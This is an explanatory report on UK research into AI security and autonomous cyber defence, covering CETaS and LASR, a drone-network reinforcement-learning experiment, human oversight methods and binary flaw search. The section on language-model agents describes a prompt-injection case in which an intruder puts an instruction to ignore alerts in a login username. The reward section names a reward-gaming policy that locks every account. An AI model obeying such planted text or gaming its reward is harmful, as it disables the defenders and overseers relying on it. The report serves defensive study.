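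Finally, somebody could steal the model, either by copying its files or by asking it enough questions to train an imitation. A thief with a copy can test thousands of painted signs on it in private and use only the successful one on the road.

In September 2023, CETaS took up the separate question of how often such attacks work outside a laboratory. *Adversarial AI* (Hinton, 2023) examined the practical realities of using them and the research on stopping them.

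### The Laboratory for AI Security Research

The government set up the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) in November 2024 to work on these problems. Pat McFadden, a senior minister, announced it at a NATO conference, with £8.2 million from the Integrated Security Fund, according to LASR (2024).

The University of Oxford's *Oxford University to Lead AI Security Research Through New National Laboratory Partnership* lists the laboratory's other members as the Institute, Queen's University Belfast, the innovation company Plexal, GCHQ, the NCSC, the Foreign Office and the science department. The government's initial investment is intended to attract substantial participation from industry. Oxford's contribution includes an initial group of ten doctoral students across five departments and research on the supply chains behind AI systems. Belfast works with companies on security technology,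 and Plexal brings in start-ups and larger firms.

Through its defence and national security grand challenge, the Institute does research for LASR's national security aims and coordinates work with other universities in the UK and allied countries. Watson was appointed to lead that grand challenge, so LASR is the clearest link between his job and the security of AI, although LASR's statements are not necessarily his own.

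LASR's results are harder to judge than its structure. Its *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth* describes aims such as safer practice and new commercial products, but doesn't give the number of flaws found or tools in use. Plexal reports in *Exploring the future of AI security as LASR Lates launches in London* that it has started a series of public events in the city. Events and doctoral places are reasonable early steps, since a doctorate takes several years, but they are not yet evidence that any AI system is safer.

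### Protecting the research itself

A hostile state may find it easier to steal from a university than from GCHQ. According to UKAuthority, a 2025 CETaS report on this risk, with Megan Hughes as lead author, made 13 recommendations. Universities hold sensitive data and models that a thief could adapt for malicious use. Stealing a tool designed to detect the misuse of AI would also let an attacker practise avoiding detection.

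ITPro's *UK AI research is under threat from hostile nations* recounts that attackers hit the University of Manchester in 2023, and that the security service MI5 briefed university leaders in April 2024 on foreign states' efforts to steal research. Yet academics had little reason to follow the government's security guidance, because their careers depend on publishing.

CETaS therefore wanted to change the incentives. Universities would have to train new staff and research students in security as a condition of their grants, and assess the risks of AI research before publishing it. A trusted body such as UKRI would oversee a shared record of risks and decisions, so that universities could learn from each other's checks. Digital Watch's *Turing Institute urges stronger AI research security* also notes the report's concern about risky international collaborations.

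The proposals have a drawback, which Hughes acknowledged when she called for a balance with academic freedom. Checks before publication could delay work that defenders need, and a central record of sensitive projects would itself be worth stealing. Training is easier to justify because it doesn't restrict research. The problem was still unresolved in September 2026, when Chatham House's *How the UK should protect its science and tech research* (2026) argued for a more systemic approach and warned that the openness British universities thrive on also exposes their work to foreign states.

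## Can AI defend a network by itself? What Watson's experiments show

Autonomous cyber defence would remove the delay that Chang, Watson and Phillips criticised in their work on the grey zone. Once a detector raises an alarm, a software agent might cut off an infected machine, restore it, or set up a decoy to waste the intruder's time. This would help organisations that cannot hire enough skilled defenders or whose defenders cannot react fast enough. But an agent can also quickly cut off the wrong machine.

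In June 2023, *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) set out a "roadmap from lab to ops" for CETaS. Five months later, Watson and five colleagues presented a lab experiment in *Canaries and Whistles* (Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2023). It tested whether software could keep a communications network running on drones that an enemy had already infected. Watson is listed last of the six authors, and the paper's claims are joint.

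### How an agent learns to defend

Much of the recent progress in the field has come from reinforcement learning, which means training an agent by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. At each step the agent observes the network, chooses an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule that links what it observes to what it does. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of

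r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a loss of 10 points five steps from now counts as a loss of about 6 today. The agent therefore has a reason to spend effort now on preventing trouble later.

The designer specifies what counts as success, through a reward, but not how to achieve it. This is convenient, but a badly chosen reward produces a bad defender. *SoK*, a review of the field by McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a policy that locks every account on the network, which could earn a high score but would be useless.

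In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network represents the policy, so the agent can respond to situations that did not occur in training. Training several agents at once is harder because each has to adapt to teammates that are also changing, and when the team scores well, it is difficult to tell which agent's action helped.

### Eighteen infected drones

The drones in the experiment provide a temporary communications network after a disaster. Somebody hid malware in the drones' firmware, the built-in software that runs the hardware, before they left the factory. The rescuers have no other drones and no time to repair these. The scenario comes from the third CAGE Challenge, a public competition that runs on a simulator called CybORG.

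Eighteen drones move at random around a square 100 units wide, and each can communicate directly with any other within 30 units. At every step, each drone tries to send a message to another, and the message may have to pass through several drones on the way. There is also a 5% chance at each step that the malware activates on one of the drones, removes the defending agent and takes full control. It then switches at random between attacking neighbouring drones, flooding a drone with traffic, blocking messages and silently intercepting them.

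An attack on a neighbouring drone succeeds half the time and gives the malware limited access to it. If the defender on that drone does not remove the malware by the next step, the malware takes full control. Removal works 90% of the time. Once the malware controls a drone, another drone can try to retake it by remote command, which works 75% of the time but uses bandwidth along the route. Defenders can also block traffic from a suspect drone and unblock it later.

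The team loses a point for each message that is blocked or intercepted, has no route, or is dropped for lack of bandwidth. Over a 500-step run, 18 drones send 9,000 messages, so the worst possible score is −9,000. A perfect score would be 0, but no defence could reliably reach it because drones sometimes drift out of range of each other. Even with the malware switched off, the average was −355.

The scores below are averages over 1,000 runs. The last column divides each score by 9,000 to give the approximate share of messages lost.

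| Defence | Average score | Standard deviation | Messages lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −8,292 | 432 | 92% |
| Standard learning agents | −7,618 | 651 | 85% |
| Learning agents that can send each other messages | −6,745 | 945 | 75% |
| Hand-written rules | −1,578 | 800 | 18% |
| Mixed team of 7 rule-based and 11 learning agents | −1,488 | 626 | 17% |

After 25 million steps of training, the standard learning agents still scored worse than one of the simplest strategies supplied with the competition. That strategy, which only removes footholds from its own drone, scored −7,397.

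### Canaries and whistles

The hand-written rules did so much better because they treat a drone's silence as a sign of infection. Every healthy drone broadcasts its identity number at each step, a signal the team call a canary. When malware removes a drone's defending agent, the broadcasts stop. Neighbouring drones notice and broadcast the infected drone's number, which other drones then pass on.

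All this fits into the 16 bits the competition allows for each broadcast. An identity number for one of 18 drones takes 5 bits, so the sender's number and the suspect's take 10. One more bit shows whether the whistle is original or repeated, which leaves 5 bits over.

A drone alerted to an infected neighbour usually blocks it, tries to retake it, then unblocks it. Just over a fifth of the time, it skips the blocking and tries to retake the neighbour at once. If no nearby drone seems infected, it uses its turn to remove any foothold an attacker has on it. These removals make up just over 80% of the rule-based agents' actions. In July 2023 these rules topped the competition's preliminary rankings, which covered 12 approaches from eight teams.

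### How much did learning add?

The team then proposed three changes to close the gap between the learning agents and the rules. A standard agent sees only the present moment, so it cannot notice that a neighbour has stopped broadcasting. One change therefore expands the agent's view to include a list of neighbours that probably need repair and the last action taken on each.

The team also trained learning agents alongside rule-based ones. They started with one learner and 17 rule-based agents and gradually increased the number of learners, stopping at 14 because results got worse after that. The best mix had 11 learners and seven rule-based agents, and Hicks and colleagues present its score of −1,488 as a new record.

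The record is real but small. The mixed team beat the rules by 90 points, while the score of either team typically varies by several hundred points from one run to the next. Averaging over 1,000 runs removes most of this noise. The uncertainty in the difference between the two averages is

√(626²/1,000 + 800²/1,000) ≈ 32 points

so the gain is about 2.8 times the uncertainty, which is more than luck in the simulated runs would normally produce. But the calculation leaves out luck in training, since a second attempt at training the same agents might have turned out better or worse. The team also reported the best of the mixes they tried, which tends to flatter the winner. In practical terms, the gain is one more message delivered out of every hundred.

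The mixed team was also more consistent, with a standard deviation of 626 against 800. This may matter more than the 90 points to rescuers who need a network that works every time.

The remaining change, to the reward used in training, seems to have lowered scores. The scoring system penalises messages that have no possible route, although no defender can do anything about them. The researchers removed this penalty during training to give the agents a cleaner, "denoised" reward, and they list this among their improvements. In their own comparison, agents trained on the denoised reward averaged −6,884, against −6,771 for those trained on the original. The loss of 114 points is about 2.7 times its uncertainty, so the evidence that the denoised reward did harm is nearly as strong as the evidence that the mixed team beat the rules. The denoised reward did make scores more consistent.

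The paper gives exactly the same average and standard deviation, −6,884 and 845, for agents with the better view, so the team seem to have tested the better view with the denoised reward already in place. If so, the better view was worth about 850 points, rather than the 730 they credited it with.

Even with that view, a team made up entirely of learning agents remained more than 5,000 points behind the rules. The learners in the mixed team also depended on the rules for their list of neighbours in need of repair, which ordinary code compiled from the canary messages in the background. The agents learned how to respond to these warnings, but people had designed the warning system. As future work, the researchers suggest letting agents invent their own signals.

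These results don't establish the limit of what learning can do. The neural networks had only two layers of 256 units, and a policy took about three and a half hours to train on a single desktop computer. The team thought 18 learners were unlikely to improve much further without some form of central coordination during training, which they had not tried.

### What the simulation leaves out

A missing canary is a reliable sign of infection only if the malware doesn't broadcast the canary itself. In the simulator it never does, because the competition's organisers wrote the malware before the canary existed. Real malware that controlled a drone could keep broadcasting the canary. Digital signatures like those that protect messages between cars would not help, since the malware would have the drone's private key. It could also falsely report healthy drones as infected and get their neighbours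 to block them. The team accept that attackers would try to turn the protocol against its users, but they did not test this.

The simulator also makes repairs too easy. The malware is supposed to be hard to remove, yet one remote command from another drone restores control 75% of the time. If the true figure were 20%, blocking infected drones might be a better use of time than retaking them, and the strategies could rank differently.

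The agents are also limited to a network of fixed size. They choose from 56 actions, three for each of the 18 drones plus two others, so they have no actions for a nineteenth drone. Office networks, however, gain and lose machines every day. Symes Thompson, Mavroudis and colleagues, all from the Institute, dealt with this in *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2024) by treating each machine as an item in a list of any length. Their tests, which were also simulated, used networks of 10, 20 and 40 machines. Their agent learned well even when the layout changed for every run, while a standard agent struggled. It also coped with network sizes it had not been trained on.

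Such problems are common across the field. McFadden and colleagues narrowed 1,603 papers on deep reinforcement learning in cybersecurity to 66, and had two reviewers check each for 11 kinds of mistake. Every paper had at least two, and the average was 5.8. The most common, in 71% of papers, concerned convergence, or whether an agent's behaviour has settled by the end of training. Only 27 of the 66 papers fully specified the problem their agent was solving. About a third modelled the problem wrongly to some degree, often by leaving out information about the past that the agent needed.

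The review excludes systems with several learning agents, so it does not assess the drone paper, though the two papers share three authors. By the review's standards, the drone paper does well in some respects. It sets out the actions, observations and rewards in full, and the team found that information about the past was missing and fixed the problem. Its weakness is that it uses a simplified world, and the review warns that success in such a world can give a false sense of security.

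Language-model agents offer a way around some of these limits. They have learned from a huge amount of text, so they can read an unfamiliar log file or manual and write a command that nobody put on a list. That makes them less dependent on one simulator. But a defender that reads text is open to prompt injection. An intruder could try to log in with an instruction as the username, such as one to ignore all further alerts, and the agent would read it in the log. An agent restricted to 56 numbered actions doesn't have this weakness, and researchers can measure its behaviour over thousands of identical runs much more easily.

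### Keeping people in charge

Dstl funded the drone research through a project called Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence, which ran from March 2022 to March 2025. Frazer-Nash, the engineering company that led part of the project, described the ambition as "Full Auto" defence for military equipment. By the final year, its *Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* (2025) described several of the results as ready to support human defenders, a more modest use. Frazer-Nash also reported that the project had built prototypes in which people and software work together, and had tried them out with military users. QinetiQ, another contractor, said in *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* (2025) that moving from demonstration to deployment would take more work on human-agent teaming, tools for fitting agents into military systems, and ways to decide whether an agent is good enough to accept.

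In 2025 Watson published the conference paper *Towards Autonomous Cyber Defence* with Chang, Hicks, Mavroudis and Phillips. It applies Systems Theoretic Process Analysis to human-machine teaming. This safety engineering method looks for ways accidents can happen even when every part works as designed.

An analyst using the method begins with the losses to avoid, such as a blackout, and the conditions that could lead to them. The next step is a diagram of who controls what, and what information comes back. For a power company, it might show an agent that can disconnect machines, an operator who can overrule the agent, and the alerts that each of them sees. The analyst then goes through every action and asks how it could do harm. Disconnecting a machine could be dangerous if the agent

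- fails to do it when an intruder is spreading,
- does it to the controller that keeps a turbine at a safe speed,
- does it too late, or before a backup is running, or
- reconnects the machine too soon.

Finally, the analyst works out how each of these could happen. The agent might disconnect the turbine controller because nobody told it that engineers were doing maintenance, and the operator might not overrule it because the alert looked routine. Neither would be faulty in the ordinary sense. The remedy would be to change what each knows or is allowed to do, and better training for the agent might make no difference.

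A guide from VTT, Finland's technical research centre, includes an optional extension for interactions between people and machines. Dstl has since funded a related cybersecurity tool. According to *Secure by design through integrated security, safety and human factors* (2026), the tool combines the method with techniques for studying how people carry out a task and what affects their performance.

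The same five researchers wrote a second conference paper in 2025, *Enhancing Cyber Resilience in Critical Infrastructure*, on how AI could strengthen what they call a three-pillar structure. A mistaken response can do the most harm in infrastructure. Taking an office laptop offline by mistake annoys its owner, but shutting down a water pump by mistake may cause the disruption the attacker wanted.

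Mavroudis, who helps to lead the Institute's cyber defence research, had told MPs in April 2024 that an AI system need not decide everything by itself, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024). A person could approve its suggestions, or receive recommendations and be free to ignore them. He saw no immediate pressure to use AI where people can cope, except to save money, but some pressure towards autonomy where there is too much data for people to handle. Asked what scared him, he said it was that "we might be pressured to deploy" AI that nobody fully understands.

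Adding a human supervisor only partly solves the problem. LASR's *Human in the Loop (HITL)* notes that the explanation a supervisor reads is often also written by an AI system, and can hide faulty logic. Waiting for approval each time would also usually make the defence too late, because malware in the drone simulation goes from a foothold to full control in a single step. A sensible compromise is to let the agent take steps that are easy to undo, such as blocking a drone for a minute, and to require approval for the rest.

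### Finding the flaw before the attack

An autonomous defender deals with an intruder who has already got in. Watson also worked on checking a device's software for known flaws before anybody relies on it. This is difficult because manufacturers usually supply only the compiled program, the machine instructions for one type of chip. The same source code looks completely different when compiled for a phone, a router or a laptop.

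*FASER* (Collyer, Watson and Phillips, 2023) first translates the instructions for different chips into one common notation. Its model then converts each function, a small unit of a program that does one job, into a list of 128 numbers. Training makes the lists more similar for versions of the same function and less similar for different functions, concentrating on the pairs that are hardest for the model. To look for a known flaw, an analyst gives the model the vulnerable function and gets back the functions in the device with the most similar lists.

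In one test, the model ranked the right function first 51% of the time from a pool of 101, against 45% for the best rival method. In another, it searched the software of a Netgear home router for known flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. It ranked the vulnerable function second on average among about 1,000, and first in more than half of the searches.

Collyer and colleagues say their approach beat all its rivals in both tests, but two different versions of the model produced those results. The version that won the first test had an average rank of 23 on the router, worse than most of the rivals. The version that won on the router only roughly matched the best rival in the first test. The router test was also small, with 16 searches, and OpenSSL was among the programs the model had trained on. Searching for a flaw in software the model had never seen would be a harder test,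 and more useful to somebody checking a new drone.
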